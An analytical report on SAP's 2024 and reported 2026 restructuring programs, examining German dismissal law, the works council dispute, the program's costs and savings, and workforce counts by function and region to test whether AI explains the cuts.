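Klein had said SAP would balance the cuts across regions, but Germany took more than its share. SAP planned to cut 7.4% of its positions worldwide, while the 2,600 positions in Germany were about 17% of the 15,500 employees Eurofound counts there. That count may well be too low, since the worldwide total in the same entry is about 8,000 below SAP's own figure for the end of 2024. But SAP would have needed about 35,000 employees in Germany, more than twice Eurofound's count, for the German cuts to match the worldwide rate.

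AI tools work as well in Walldorf as anywhere else, so AI alone can't explain why Germany lost more jobs. More of the jobs SAP wanted to cut may have been in Germany, or its German staff may have been older or more expensive.

According to Mitchell, the European Works Council wrote in its email that SAP seemed to have decided "solely or primarily based on costs", without regard for what employees, teams and sites were worth to customers. This is weak evidence about SAP's motive, because employee representatives have an interest in making job cuts look short-sighted.

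They also complained that management had not explained exactly which inefficiencies it wanted to remove. If AI tools had already been doing the work of particular teams, management could have named those teams.

### Who left, and how

SAP lost a third more people in Germany than it had planned. Eurofound's final count is 3,479, or 879 more than the 2,600 positions in the leaked email. Those extra departures account for 44% to 88% of the 1,000 to 2,000 positions that SAP added to the worldwide program in July 2024.

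In April 2024, an SAP spokesperson said the company would offer affected German employees other jobs inside SAP as well as voluntary programs, according to Eulerpool's *SAP plans major job cuts in Germany* (2024), an item on an investor website. More people left than SAP had planned to cut, so the German part of the program was mainly a way for employees to leave, even if some also retrained.

Eurofound records how many Germans took early retirement and how many took severance pay, but not how much SAP paid them. It lists no compulsory redundancies in Germany. Neither Eurofound nor Mitchell's account of the email gives the number of dismissals outside Germany, so these sources can't show where SAP dismissed people outright.

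*SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026), an article in the Swiss trade magazine Netzwoche, makes the 2024 program look much gentler than it was. It reports that the program affected 10,000 positions but that only about 3,500 employees eventually left. That second figure covers only Germany, so a reader who took it as the worldwide total would conclude that nearly two-thirds of the affected employees had stayed.

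The earlier programs are less well documented. SAP published no breakdown by function in 2019 or 2023. The record shows which countries had leave offers in 2019, but not where people left. In 2023, SAP narrowed some products but did not say how many jobs it would cut from each.

Between the 2024 program and the one now reported, SAP also announced smaller cuts. In July 2025 it said it would cut 1% to 2% of its positions that year, up to about 2,200, and Klein said similar cuts could follow in later years. Finance chief Dominik Asam compared these small, regular cuts to brushing your teeth, which gave heise's *Like brushing your teeth* its title. SAP gave heise no breakdown by region or department and left open whether it would use its new performance ratings to choose who had to go. If it did, the cuts would fall on people whose managers had rated them poorly, whether or not AI could do their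 jobs.

### Choosing by age

About 80% of the people who left SAP in Germany took early retirement, so who left depended in large part on age. SAP aimed its offer at older employees, although AI that could replace a 57-year-old programmer could also replace a 35-year-old in an identical job.

Early retirement also brings forward departures that would have happened anyway. Germany's standard retirement age is rising to 67, so a 60-year-old who left in 2024 would probably have retired by 2031 without any program.

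SAP could refuse volunteers, which complicates the argument. At least 1,500 of the Germans who had shown interest in leaving stayed, either because SAP refused them or because they changed their minds. If SAP kept the people whose work AI couldn't do, the group that left would partly reflect what AI can do. SAP said it wanted to keep vital skills, which is consistent with selecting people that way, but equally consistent with keeping a good salesperson or the last engineer who understands an old product.

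Management can reply that it doesn't matter who leaves as long as enough people do, because SAP can fill their posts with people who have different skills. SAP's reported hiring plans for 2026 are consistent with this argument. Netzwoche, citing the Süddeutsche Zeitung, reports that Klein wants 400 to 500 more data scientists and extra staff to introduce new products at customers. Total headcount might therefore stay stable despite the cuts.

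This supports the investment claim but not the efficiency claim, because SAP still pays a salary for every post it refills. The numbers are also small so far, since even 500 data scientists would fill only 5% of 10,000 vacated positions. Netzwoche gives no figure for the staff who would work with customers.

In heise's *Salary increases at SAP*, Eberhard Schick, then chair of the German works council, complained that a small pay rise would not motivate employees "to fill the gaps created by the departure of many experienced colleagues". He was arguing for more money, so he had reason to stress the extra load, but his complaint suggests that AI had not taken over most of the leavers' work.

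Schick also questioned whether SAP needed to replace people to get new skills. When SAP announced the 2025 cuts, he said the company should spend the severance money on training its existing staff, especially in AI, according to the dpa-AFX news agency report *'Kulturwandel'* (2025). Whether that would work depends on how many employees could learn the new jobs.

### What German law requires before mass cuts

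German employers can cut jobs for business reasons, but compulsory redundancy is slow and employees can challenge it in court. Under the Protection Against Dismissal Act, the employer must show that the job is no longer needed and that it has no other suitable vacancy for the employee. If it has to choose among people in comparable jobs, it must consider their length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability. It may exempt people whose skills it particularly needs from this selection.

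These criteria tend to protect older employees, who often have long service. Early retirement therefore lets SAP agree departures with people it would find hard to dismiss. If SAP used compulsory redundancies in Germany, the cuts would probably fall more heavily on younger employees with short service.

An employer that wants to dismiss 30 or more people within 30 days at an establishment with at least 500 employees must first consult the works council and notify the employment agency. The dismissals normally can't take effect until a month after that notification. Departures by agreement count towards the threshold if the employer initiated them, so a large voluntary program can trigger the same duties.

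A separate law, the Works Constitution Act, also requires management to negotiate with the works council over how to carry out a mass job cut. The two sides usually agree on a social plan, which sets severance pay and other compensation. The works council can't forbid the cuts, but if the two sides can't agree on compensation, a conciliation board can generally impose a social plan.

A compulsory redundancy could test the efficiency claim unusually directly. If the employee sued, SAP would have to explain to a labour court why it no longer needed anyone in that job and how the remaining work would get done. If AI was the reason, SAP would need to describe what the AI did. SAP doesn't have to give this explanation to employees who sign severance agreements, so the German departures of 2024 produced no such evidence.

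*The uphill struggle of restructuring*, an editorial in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, argues that rules like these have come to paralyse companies. It uses SAP as its example but concedes that SAP can cope. The 2024 program is better evidence that SAP can cope than that the rules are paralysing, because SAP exceeded its German target within about a year. The rules affected how SAP cut jobs and what it had to pay, but they didn't prevent the cuts.

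### The dispute over the 2026 framework agreement

Reports conflict on whether SAP's German staff will still have a guarantee against compulsory redundancy when the new program begins. Dina relays Bloomberg's report that the works council negotiated a job guarantee through 2028. WirtschaftsWoche repeated the claim from an October Handelsblatt article and concluded that SAP would again have to rely on voluntary leave and early retirement in Germany.

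The technology news site heise called this wrong. According to Cornelißen, heise reported that SAP's existing job security agreement expires at the end of 2026. On 1 October, the Heidelberg branch of IG Metall, a large industrial union with members at SAP, had already criticised the new framework agreement. It said the agreement mainly set severance pay levels and did not expressly rule out compulsory redundancies.

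The end date of the old agreement is well supported. Before this dispute began, heise wrote in its report on the 2025 cuts that an agreement protected the German workforce from redundancies until 2026. The disagreement is about what replaces that agreement.

The news outlets and the union may be describing the same document. A framework agreement could run until 2028 and cover job security without banning dismissals, and a reporter who knew only its subject and end date might mistake it for an extension of the old guarantee. This is a guess, but it would explain why several serious outlets reported a guarantee that the union couldn't find.

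The agreement at Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, explicitly rules out job cuts for operational reasons until the end of 2029, according to IG Metall Berlin (2024). If IG Metall is right, SAP's new framework has no such clause.

IG Metall has its own reasons to criticise the deal, which its rivals probably negotiated. The list it supports won 11 of the 45 seats in the March 2026 works council election, more than any other. But the new council elected Nathalie Boulay, from a rival list, to replace Schick as chair, and gave both deputy posts to other lists. In *Nathalie Boulay zur Betriebsratsvorsitzenden SAP SE gewählt. Pro Mitbestimmung geht leer aus* (2026), IG Metall Heidelberg complains that the council still has strong reservations about unions.

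The union's claim about the missing ban is still credible because it is easy to check. German law requires an employer to make such agreements available to its staff, and SAP SE, the group's parent company, has a single works council for all its German sites. Thousands of employees could therefore have noticed if the union had overlooked a ban. The union's broader judgement that the framework doesn't protect jobs is more open to dispute.

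The framework could save many jobs without explicitly banning dismissals if it requires SAP to offer employees another post or retraining first. Cornelißen doesn't mention any such requirement in his summary, or what pay an employee would keep after moving to another post. He advises SAP's German staff not to rely on a guarantee and to ask the works council what their agreement promises.

On this evidence, SAP's German staff will probably have weaker protection in 2027 than they had in 2024. The old agreement would end less than a month before WirtschaftsWoche's sources expect SAP to announce the program. SAP usually announces such programs in January, so the timing may be a coincidence. Without the agreement, SAP would still have to follow Germany's ordinary dismissal rules.

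The loss of a guarantee could also persuade more people to leave voluntarily. Employees protected from dismissal can safely refuse an offer and wait for a better one. Without that protection, those who refuse risk being dismissed later, perhaps for less money. High severance rates in the framework would reduce that risk, so the terms IG Metall called mere payoff protection may still strengthen employees' position.

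### Where SAP could cut most easily

SAP would face the fewest legal obstacles in the United States. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without showing that their job has disappeared. Private employers don't have works councils like Germany's, and federal law doesn't generally require severance pay.

SAP sought more flexible labour agreements in Israel before reports of the new program appeared. The Israeli business news site CTech reported that SAP had dropped a voluntary retirement plan there and given 60 days' notice to end its collective agreements. SAP told Davar, another Israeli news site, that the old agreements no longer suited the industry and that it wanted one that reflected the sector's needs "in the age of artificial intelligence". It said its centres around the world had already adopted more flexible arrangements.

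The attempt failed. Israel's labour ministry ruled it unlawful, according to Histadrut, the country's main trade union federation. Marcus reports in *The battle is over, SAP Israel workers secure landmark collective agreement* that the two sides then signed a three-year agreement for 800 employees, with severance of up to 33 salaries. Only a small part of SAP's workforce is in Israel, but the episode shows that SAP tried to loosen job protections in 2026 and gave AI as one reason.

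The table compares the main obstacles to compulsory redundancy in these countries.

| Country | Main obstacle to compulsory redundancy |
|---|---|
| Germany, until the end of 2026 | Job security agreement that protects against redundancies |
| Germany from 2027, if Bloomberg is right | Job guarantee through 2028 |
| Germany from 2027, if heise and IG Metall are right | Dismissal law, works council talks and agreed severance |
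| Israel | Three-year collective agreement with high severance |
| United States | Advance notice of some large layoffs |

The American layoff notices could be useful evidence in 2027. Under the federal WARN Act, a large employer must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and the notice to state authorities normally lists the site, the number of people and their job titles. These notices might provide the first breakdown by function for any of SAP's programs. The breakdown would be incomplete because the Act generally covers only layoffs of at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the staff there. Some states have stricter rules. Voluntary departures don't count, so the notices would leave out anyone who accepted an offer to leave.

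These legal differences help explain the WirtschaftsWoche insider's remark that more volunteers in Germany would mean fewer departures in the United States. Suppose SAP has a fixed worldwide target of 10,000 job cuts and can't easily dismiss people in Germany. If 3,500 people there volunteered to leave, SAP would have to cut 6,500 jobs in other countries, compared with 8,500 if 1,500 volunteered.

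In the 2024 program, German volunteers did not reduce the cuts elsewhere. SAP had planned to cut 5,400 positions outside Germany. When the German offer attracted more people than planned, SAP raised the worldwide total to between 9,000 and 10,000. Subtracting the 3,479 German departures leaves about 5,500 to 6,500 for other countries, roughly 100 to 1,100 more than originally planned. SAP could treat its 2026 total as fixed, so that more departures in Germany would mean fewer elsewhere, but American employees have little reason to count on that.

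It is also unclear how many employees in Germany would volunteer this time. Nearly 2,800 people took early retirement in the last program, so fewer older employees could accept a similar offer. But at least 1,500 who had shown interest didn't leave under that program. Those still at SAP are now about two years closer to retirement, and staying may soon offer them less protection if heise is right about the old agreement.

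## What the programs cost and saved

SAP's 2024 program cost 57% more than the company first estimated. In January 2024 SAP projected restructuring expenses of around €2 billion for about 8,000 positions. By the end of the year it had booked €3.144 billion, according to SAP's performance review. That was about 9% of the year's revenue.

### How €2 billion became €3.1 billion

SAP raised its estimate twice, slightly to €2.2 billion in the spring and then to €3 billion in July, as Asam explained in Börsen-Zeitung's *We need to listen more carefully to our employees*. On its July call with investors, SAP (2024) attributed the second increase mainly to the response to its voluntary leave programs.

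The larger number of positions accounted for €500 million of the overrun, since 10,000 positions at the original €250,000 each would have cost €2.5 billion. The other €644 million came from a higher average cost per position.

On the July call, UBS analyst Michael Briest said that roughly €1 billion for another 1,000 to 2,000 people looked more like the price of a European program than an American one. Asam confirmed that more people than expected were taking the "relatively expensive" early retirement offer in Germany, but added that these employees were "also expensive resources".

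By SAP's figures, the July increase was €800 million, or €400,000 to €800,000 for each added position. This range probably overstates the cost of the added cuts, because eliminating some of the original 8,000 positions may also have cost more than planned.

SAP's tax rate also suggests that much of the expense fell in Germany. SAP (2024) reported an effective tax rate of 33.0% for the third quarter of 2024, up from 27.8% a year earlier. It explained that the restructuring had caused tax losses in Germany, which temporarily stopped it from offsetting certain other taxes there.

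### Why the press gives different totals

SAP books most of the expense when it commits to an offer, which can be months before it pays anyone. By the end of June 2024 it had booked €2.9 billion, including an estimate for employees who had not yet decided whether to accept. It paid only about €500 million in the second quarter.

SAP paid out about another €0.3 billion in the third quarter. The Stack reports a full-year payout of €2.5 billion, which leaves about €1.7 billion for the first and fourth quarters. SAP probably paid most of that in the fourth, since Asam had said that many leavers in its "largest country", presumably Germany, would stay on the payroll until 31 December.

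SAP originally assumed it would finish paying in 2024, but about €0.6 billion of the booked expense was still unpaid at the end of the year. This fits Asam's warning in July that a "mid-triple-digit million amount" would move into 2025.

Newspapers have therefore printed several totals for the same program, most of them correct for what they measure.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| €2 billion | SAP's estimate in January 2024 |
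| €2.2 billion | SAP's estimate in spring 2024 |
| €2.5 billion | Cash paid out during 2024 |
| €3 billion | SAP's estimate in July 2024 |
| €3.1 billion | Expenses booked in 2024 (€3,144 million) |
| €3.2 billion | Probably the program's total, with expenses booked in 2025 |

The explanation for the €3.2 billion figure is an inference. It holds only if SAP booked between about €6 million and €105 million more in 2025, which is plausible for a program due to end early that year. The €3,144 million is SAP's total restructuring expense for 2024, so it may include small sums for other measures.

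The Stack's headline gives €2.5 billion as the program's cost, which leaves out the money SAP had already committed but not yet paid.

### The cost per position

The table divides each program's cost by the number of positions. The 2019 cost is only the round "billion-euro" figure in AFP's headline. For 2023 the table uses the €215 million that SAP booked that year and the count of about 3,000 jobs from Orru and Seal's (2024) report on the start of the next program.

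| Program | Cost | Positions | Cost per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About €1 billion | 4,400 | €227,000 |
| 2023 | €215 million | 3,000 | €72,000 |
| 2024, as first planned | €2 billion | 8,000 | €250,000 |
| 2024, as booked | €3,144 million | 10,000 | €314,000 |

If the final number for 2024 was 9,000 rather than 10,000, each position cost about €349,000.

The cost per departure was higher than the cost per position, because the 10,000 positions include those of people who retrained and stayed. Klein had hoped to handle two-thirds of the original positions through voluntary leave. Assuming SAP spent the whole amount on people who left, each departure cost about €472,000 if two-thirds of the final 10,000 left, and about €349,000 if 90% did. The 2019 figure doesn't need this adjustment, since SAP expected all 4,400 people to leave.

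The 2024 program cost almost 15 times as much as the 2023 one but affected only about three times as many positions. The number of jobs is a poor guide to a program's cost, which depends heavily on employees' age, length of service and country. A German employee near the end of a long career, for example, is expensive to buy out. SAP did not say in 2023 how or where it would make the cuts, so the lower cost may reflect cuts in cheaper countries or among employees with shorter careers. SAP may also have booked some of the expense in another year.

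These costs don't show whether AI could do the work, because an early retirement offer costs the same whatever SAP plans to do with the job.

### How long the savings take to cover the cost

In January 2024 SAP raised its target for 2025 non-IFRS operating profit by about €0.5 billion because it expected efficiency gains from the program. It added another €0.2 billion in July, when the program grew.

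Dividing cost by yearly savings gives a simple payback period:

- January plan: €2 billion ÷ €0.5 billion = 4 years
- July increase: €0.8 billion ÷ €0.2 billion = 4 years
- Whole program, as booked: €3.144 billion ÷ €0.7 billion = about 4.5 years

Asam gave investors a similar ratio, a "4x factor" between cost and savings. He expected nearly the full yearly savings from 1 January 2025, so on these figures the program would pay for itself around mid-2029.

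The calculation probably understates what SAP saved on the positions it cut, because the profit target already allowed for reinvestment. If SAP cut €1.5 billion in salaries and spent €0.8 billion of that on new staff, for example, its profit would rise by only €0.7 billion. The forecast gain works out at €70,000 per affected position, which is probably well below the cost of employing an experienced SAP engineer in Germany, so SAP evidently planned to spend much of the savings again.

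The target also covered only one year. Klein expected the program to improve SAP's costs in 2026 too, which would shorten the payback period if the gains grew.

Early retirement has the opposite effect. If an employee would have retired in 2027 anyway, and SAP would not have filled the post afterwards, leaving at the end of 2024 saves about three years of salary. SAP would not recover a payout that takes four and a half years of salary savings to offset, although it would presumably pay less to someone so close to retirement.

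Asam's account of the extra 1,000 to 2,000 positions is more informative about the AI rationale than the totals are. When an employee in Germany volunteered to leave, SAP refused if it would have to hire a direct replacement, because there was "no business case". It could accept if it was able to use the post for a scarcer skill or to consolidate teams in cheaper regions, and in some cases it left the post unfilled.

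Asam did not mention AI in that explanation. Hiring data scientists in place of other staff would fit the investment claim, but moving a job to a country with lower wages has nothing to do with AI. The posts that SAP left empty could include some that AI had made unnecessary.

On the same call, Klein said he expected automating SAP's internal processes with AI to save an amount "in the triple-digit million range", or €100 million to €999 million. He gave no date and did not say whether these savings were part of the expected €0.7 billion gain. If they were, AI might have accounted for anywhere from a seventh of the gain to all of it.

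### What happened in 2025

In January 2024, SAP added €0.5 billion to its 2025 profit target because of the restructuring program. The published target still fell from €11.5 billion to €10.0 billion, because SAP also began deducting the cost of paying staff in shares, which took off about €2 billion. In July, SAP raised the target to €10.2 billion.

Even if the program worked as planned, it would provide a fairly small part of the increase in operating profit that SAP expected. Non-IFRS operating profit was €6.51 billion in 2023 under the new definition, and SAP aimed to raise it by about €3.7 billion in two years. The program's €0.7 billion was 19% of that increase, so the rest had to come from elsewhere, such as cloud growth and better cloud margins.

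An online summary of SAP's 2025 integrated report gives cloud revenue of €21.02 billion, short of the target of more than €21.5 billion. Free cash flow was €8.24 billion, above the target of about €8.0 billion. SAP had based its targets on an exchange rate of $1.10 to the euro, but the euro was stronger for most of 2025, which reduced the euro value of sales made in dollars.

The same summary lists an operating profit of €9.62 billion without naming the measure. If this is the IFRS figure, it deducts restructuring and other expenses that the €10.2 billion target excluded, so it does not show that SAP missed the target. SAP wrote in its review of 2025 that it had exceeded the profit and cash flow outlook it gave at the start of that year. The profit target was therefore probably at least within reach, but exceeding the outlook does not show how much the restructuring contributed.

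SAP gave four reasons for its higher profitability in 2025: lower restructuring expenses, lower share-based pay, a better cloud margin and "a more efficient cost structure". Only the last is clearly the kind of saving the program was supposed to produce, and SAP did not give an amount for it.

SAP booked almost all of the program's cost in 2024, so lower restructuring expenses improved its 2025 accounts. Comparing the two years under IFRS therefore makes the recovery look much stronger than it was. Non-IFRS operating profit, which SAP uses for its targets, is biased in a different way because it excludes the program's cost but includes the savings.

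The same problem applies to cash flow, which nearly doubled in 2025, rising by a little under €4.1 billion. If SAP paid the remaining €0.6 billion of the program that year, its restructuring payouts fell by about €1.9 billion, which would explain nearly half of the increase. SAP had also told investors in July 2024 that better management of working capital (money tied up in items such as unpaid invoices) would help it reach the cash target.

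The €0.7 billion forecast by the program's managers is therefore still the best estimate of what the program added to profit in 2025. The results are consistent with that gain, but also with one half as large, because changes in cloud margins and exchange rates could easily hide the difference.

SAP's restructuring expenses did not capture the effect on staff morale. In July 2024 SAP lowered its forecast for employee engagement, an index based on staff surveys, from 76–80% to 70–74%. Asam acknowledged that losing valued colleagues had affected the mood. The index was back at 76% in 2025, the bottom of the range SAP had originally forecast for 2024.

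### What 10,000 positions might cost now

SAP could afford another program of this size. SAP's *Quarterly Statement Q2 2026* (2026) shows a non-IFRS operating profit of €2,743 million for April to June and free cash flow of €3,002 million. The IFRS operating profit was €2,643 million, only €100 million lower, because SAP had hardly any restructuring expenses to deduct.

The next quarter was also strong. Profit after tax reached €2.27 billion, or €1.96 per share, according to dpa-AFX's *SAP SE Q3 Income Rises* (2026). SAP (2026) reported that its current cloud backlog, the contracted cloud revenue it expects to receive over the next 12 months, had grown 28% to €24.1 billion. EconoTimes reported that SAP kept its full-year forecast for non-IFRS operating profit at €11.8 billion to €12.2 billion.

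SAP also has enough money for large share buybacks, so it does not need to cut jobs to stay solvent. In January 2026 it announced a buyback of up to €10 billion by the end of 2027, and it had spent about €2.6 billion by June.

No estimate of the 2026 plan's cost has appeared, but the earlier programs give a rough idea of the range. The following figures are not a forecast.

| Cost per position | Cost of 10,000 positions |
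|---|---|
| 2024 program, as booked (€314,000) | €3.1 billion |
| 2024 program, as first planned (€250,000) | €2.5 billion |
| 2023 program (€72,000) | €0.7 billion |

At Asam's ratio of four to one, a program costing €3.1 billion would need to add almost €0.8 billion a year to profit. That is about 6.5% of the operating profit SAP forecasts for 2026.

The cost would probably depend most on how many employees leave in Germany, their ages, and the severance rates in the new framework agreement. Departures in the United States would probably be cheaper. SAP told investors that people there left quickly in 2024, partly through measures Asam called "nonvoluntary", and that the savings began in May. Retraining employees would also lower the cost per position, though SAP would keep paying them.

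If SAP announces the program in January 2027, most of the expense would probably fall in that year's accounts. An initial budget of €3 billion for 10,000 positions would suggest that SAP again expects many older German employees to leave, while €1 billion would suggest cheaper departures abroad or a lot of retraining.

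## Workforce counts before and after the 2024 program

SAP's workforce was almost the same size just after the 2024 program as before it, and most of its growth since 2023 came later. By September 2026 the company had about 5,500 more full-time equivalents than at the end of 2023. In 2024 SAP promised to keep the total roughly level, but finance chief Dominik Asam now expects it to fall.

### SAP's totals in a single unit

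Press reports give four figures for SAP's workforce: 107,602 for the end of 2023, 109,973 for 2024, 111,397 for 2025 and 113,076 for September 2026. The first and last are full-time equivalents (FTE), but the middle two count people, as SAP's totals for full-time and part-time staff confirm. SAP grew by 1,519 FTE, or 1,416 people, in 2024. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a misleading increase of 2,371 because it mixes the two measures.

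All figures in the table are full-time equivalents (FTE). The table has two columns for totals because SAP, which owned the American survey software maker Qualtrics from January 2019 until 2023, later removed Qualtrics staff from its figures for 2021 and 2022.

| Date | Total with Qualtrics | Total without Qualtrics | Gained through acquisitions in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | – | 96,498 | – |
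| End of 2019 | 100,330 | – | – |
| End of 2020 | 102,430 | – | – |
| End of 2021 | 107,415 | 102,658 | – |
| End of 2022 | 111,961 | 106,312 | 385 |
| End of 2023 | – | 107,602 | 558 |
| End of 2024 | – | 109,121 | 912 |
| End of 2025 | – | 110,650 | 375 |
| June 2026 | – | 112,019 | 503 |
| September 2026 | – | 113,076 | – |

Most of the totals come from SAP's own reports. The totals with Qualtrics for 2019, 2021 and 2022 come from *SAP SE (SAPGF)*, a page on the financial data site Stock Analysis. The September 2026 total is the press figure. A footnote in SAP's *Mitarbeitende* ("Employees") confirms that the 2020 total includes Qualtrics.

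The sale of Qualtrics makes the 2023 program look far more drastic than it was. Stock Analysis shows a loss of 4,359 employees that year, but excluding Qualtrics, SAP grew by 1,290, including 558 people from acquired companies. Klein had announced a headcount reduction of about 2.5%, so SAP must have hired more people than it lost.

SAP's total headcount also rose during the 2019 program, by 3,832. Some of that increase was Qualtrics staff, but the totals don't show how much, so 2019 is weaker evidence that SAP replaced the people who left.

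### Why the end of 2024 is too early

Many German employees who accepted offers in 2024 stayed on the payroll until 31 December, so the year-end total probably still included them. SAP's turnover rates fit this timing. Among employees over 50 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, turnover was 5.9% in 2024 and 27.6% in 2025. In the Americas, where employees left sooner, turnover in the same age group peaked at 28.3% in 2024.

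SAP's workforce fell by 934 in the first three months of 2025, to 108,187, according to Stock Analysis' *SAP SE (FRA:SAP1)*. It had probably also dipped during 2024. The average of that year's month-end totals was 107,155, lower than the totals for March, September and December, so the workforce must have been smaller at some point between those months. The dip most likely came in the middle of the year, after many of the American departures and before the autumn's hiring and acquisitions.

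June 2025 is a better date for the comparison because the program had ended and most of the German leavers had gone by then. SAP's *Half-Year Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 108,929 for that month, 1,327 more than at the end of 2023. Acquisitions account for 912 of the increase. Without them, SAP had grown by about 400, or 0.4%, so it had almost exactly kept its promise of a stable headcount.

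About three-quarters of the growth since 2023 came after June 2025, so it is a poor measure of the program. It does show that SAP didn't treat the smaller workforce as permanent.

### How the total rose despite 10,000 affected positions

SAP loses and hires thousands of people every year, even without a restructuring program. Multiplying its turnover rate by its average workforce gives about 8,400 departures in 2024 and 9,000 in 2025. The table uses these figures to estimate how many people SAP hired.

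| End of 2023 to end of 2025 | FTE |
|---|---|
| Workforce at the start | 107,602 |
| Departures (estimate) | −17,300 |
| Gained through acquisitions | +1,287 |
| Hiring (the remainder) | +19,100 |
| Workforce at the end | 110,650 |

SAP hired almost twice as many people as there were positions affected by the program. Most of these hires replaced people who left through normal turnover, and the totals can't show which hires filled positions the program had emptied.

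Reported hires and departures for 2025 give a similar picture. SAP hired 10,241 people from outside and lost 8,993, a net gain of 1,248, but its headcount rose by 1,424. Acquisitions added 375 FTE, about 200 more than needed to explain the other 176. This discrepancy, under 0.2% of the workforce, may come from comparing headcount with turnover, which SAP calculates in FTE, or from people starting and ending long periods of leave. The published figures aren't enough to determine the cause.

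SAP's turnover was 6.0% in 2023. At that rate, about 13,000 people would have left over the next two years anyway, so the program coincided with only about 4,300 additional departures. If the mid-2026 rate of 5.6% is used as the baseline instead, the figure is about 5,200. Both estimates are around half the number of affected positions.

More than 5,000 people could still have left through the program, because some of those who took severance would have resigned anyway, and fewer people may have resigned while they waited for an offer. Retraining probably explains much of the rest, because SAP's turnover rate leaves out internal transfers. Still, given the estimate, the program is unlikely to have removed close to 10,000 people who would otherwise have stayed.

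Nearly all the extra departures were among employees over 50, whose turnover worldwide rose from 6.5% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 19.5% in 2025. Turnover barely changed among those aged 30 to 50, going from 5.7% to 6.2% and then 5.2%, and it fell in both years among those under 30. German law and the German early retirement offer therefore do not fully explain the selection by age.

According to Cornelißen, heise claims that SAP has added around 15,000 jobs since the 2024 program. That is too high for net growth, which has been only 5,474 since the end of 2023, and too low for total hiring, which was about 19,000 in 2024 and 2025 alone. heise may have estimated how many positions SAP created. If SAP removed 10,000 positions and still ended up with almost 5,500 more than before, it must have created about 15,500. This calculation assumes that all 10,000 positions disappeared, including those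 whose holders retrained.

### Functions that grew and shrank

Sales and marketing was the only function that got smaller.

| Function (FTE) | End of 2023 | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | 13,080 | 14,148 | 14,752 | +12.8% |
| Services | 18,672 | 18,732 | 18,741 | +0.4% |
| Research and development | 36,444 | 37,174 | 38,309 | +5.1% |
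| Sales and marketing | 27,728 | 26,467 | 27,382 | −1.2% |
| General and administration | 6,704 | 7,157 | 7,415 | +10.6% |
| Infrastructure | 4,975 | 5,252 | 5,419 | +8.9% |
| Total | 107,602 | 108,929 | 112,019 | +4.1% |

Sales and marketing lost 1,261 FTE, or 4.5%, by June 2025, but SAP had restored 915 a year later. If AI had made those salespeople unnecessary, SAP would have had little reason to rebuild the department so soon. It may have wanted to replace them with people who had experience selling cloud subscriptions or AI products, which would fit the investment claim. Bloomberg's sources name sales as a main target again in 2026, so SAP may soon cut some of the jobs it has just added.

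SAP's administrative workforce grew more than twice as fast as the company as a whole, which fits poorly with the efficiency claim. Finance, personnel and legal departments do a lot of the routine paperwork that companies usually hope to automate first. AI might have kept administration from growing even faster, and a change in how SAP classifies jobs could account for part of the increase. But the counts show no sign of AI-driven savings large enough to shrink the department.

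Customer support doesn't have its own row. SAP's accounts group the costs of running the cloud with those of supporting licensed software, and "cloud and software" staff are probably grouped the same way. In the first half of 2026, the cost of licences and support fell 8% while the cost of the cloud rose 22%. Support teams could therefore have shrunk considerably without a visible drop in the "cloud and software" row, and customers leaving the older software would be enough to explain the reduction.

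The tables also do not identify AI jobs, since a data scientist and a programmer who maintains an old payroll product can both count as research and development. According to a summary by Alpha Spread, an investment site, SAP told investors on its October 2025 call that it was shifting developers into AI and data science without a large increase in headcount. The 1% growth in research and development during 2025 is consistent with that account, but also with many others, and a summary is weaker evidence than a transcript. *SAP wants workers to create new AI-powered jobs* (Hale, 2026) reports that SAP also refocused its hiring on AI roles in July 2026.

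### The shift towards Asia

The next table lists acquisitions separately because they hide part of the shift between regions. Some rows differ from the total by one or two because of rounding.

| Region (FTE) | End of 2023 | June 2026 | Gained through acquisitions | Change without acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 49,191 | 51,345 | 784 | +1,370 |
| Americas | 28,515 | 28,195 | 714 | −1,034 |
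| Asia and the Pacific | 29,897 | 32,479 | 293 | +2,289 |
| Total | 107,602 | 112,019 | 1,790 | +2,627 |

Asia and the Pacific accounted for 87% of the growth that didn't come from acquisitions. SAP added 1,211 FTE in research and development there and 1,070 in cloud and software, about two-thirds of the worldwide increase in each. Research and development in the Americas barely changed, from 5,884 FTE at the end of 2023 to 5,883 in June 2026.

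The table is better evidence that SAP moved work than that it automated it. Asam told investors in 2024 that SAP could use vacated posts to consolidate teams in cheaper regions, and the largest gains were in Asia. Much of that region is cheaper than Germany or the United States, but it also includes Japan and Australia, and the table doesn't list countries separately. Some of the new staff may also build AI products, so the shift is compatible with the investment claim.

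Europe's growth is harder to interpret because the regional total includes Germany, where SAP lost 3,479 people through the program. SAP could have replaced them in Germany or hired elsewhere in the region. Turnover in Asia and the Pacific fell slightly in both 2024 and 2025, so however SAP handled the affected positions there, it didn't cause a wave of departures.

### Asam expects the total to fall

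SAP's headcount rose by 2,426 FTE, or 2.2%, from the end of 2025 to September 2026. Its purchase of Reltio, a data management company, in May accounts for 503 of the increase. Dina reports that Asam told a Morgan Stanley conference in November 2026 that headcount had increased "a little bit" over the year and that he "would be really surprised" if the trend did not reverse.

The main difference between the two programs may be their expected effect on the size of SAP's workforce. In 2024 SAP paired its cuts with a plan to hire about as many people as it lost. Asam now expects a smaller workforce, although his remark at an investor conference carries less weight than the forecast in the 2024 notice. In the words Dina quotes, he gave no size or date for the decrease and didn't link it to AI or to a restructuring program.

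His prediction could come true without a restructuring program if SAP continues the hiring freeze it began in July. A year of turnover at the mid-2026 rate, with no replacements, would reduce the workforce to about 106,700, slightly below its level before the 2024 program. Any decline before the end of 2026 would almost certainly have to come from employees leaving without being replaced, because SAP forecast in July that restructuring expenses for the whole year would be at most €20 million.

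SAP's headcount after 10,000 cuts would depend on how many of the posts it refilled. If it refilled none and everything else stayed the same, it would have about 103,000 FTE, roughly as many as at the end of 2021, excluding Qualtrics. If it refilled half, it would return to about its size at the end of 2023.

A lasting fall in headcount while revenue kept growing would fit the efficiency claim better than SAP's totals after 2024 do. But it wouldn't show that AI had replaced the people who left, because SAP could also reduce headcount by dropping products, selling a business or using more contractors, who don't appear in its employee counts.

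## What happened to SAP's AI products

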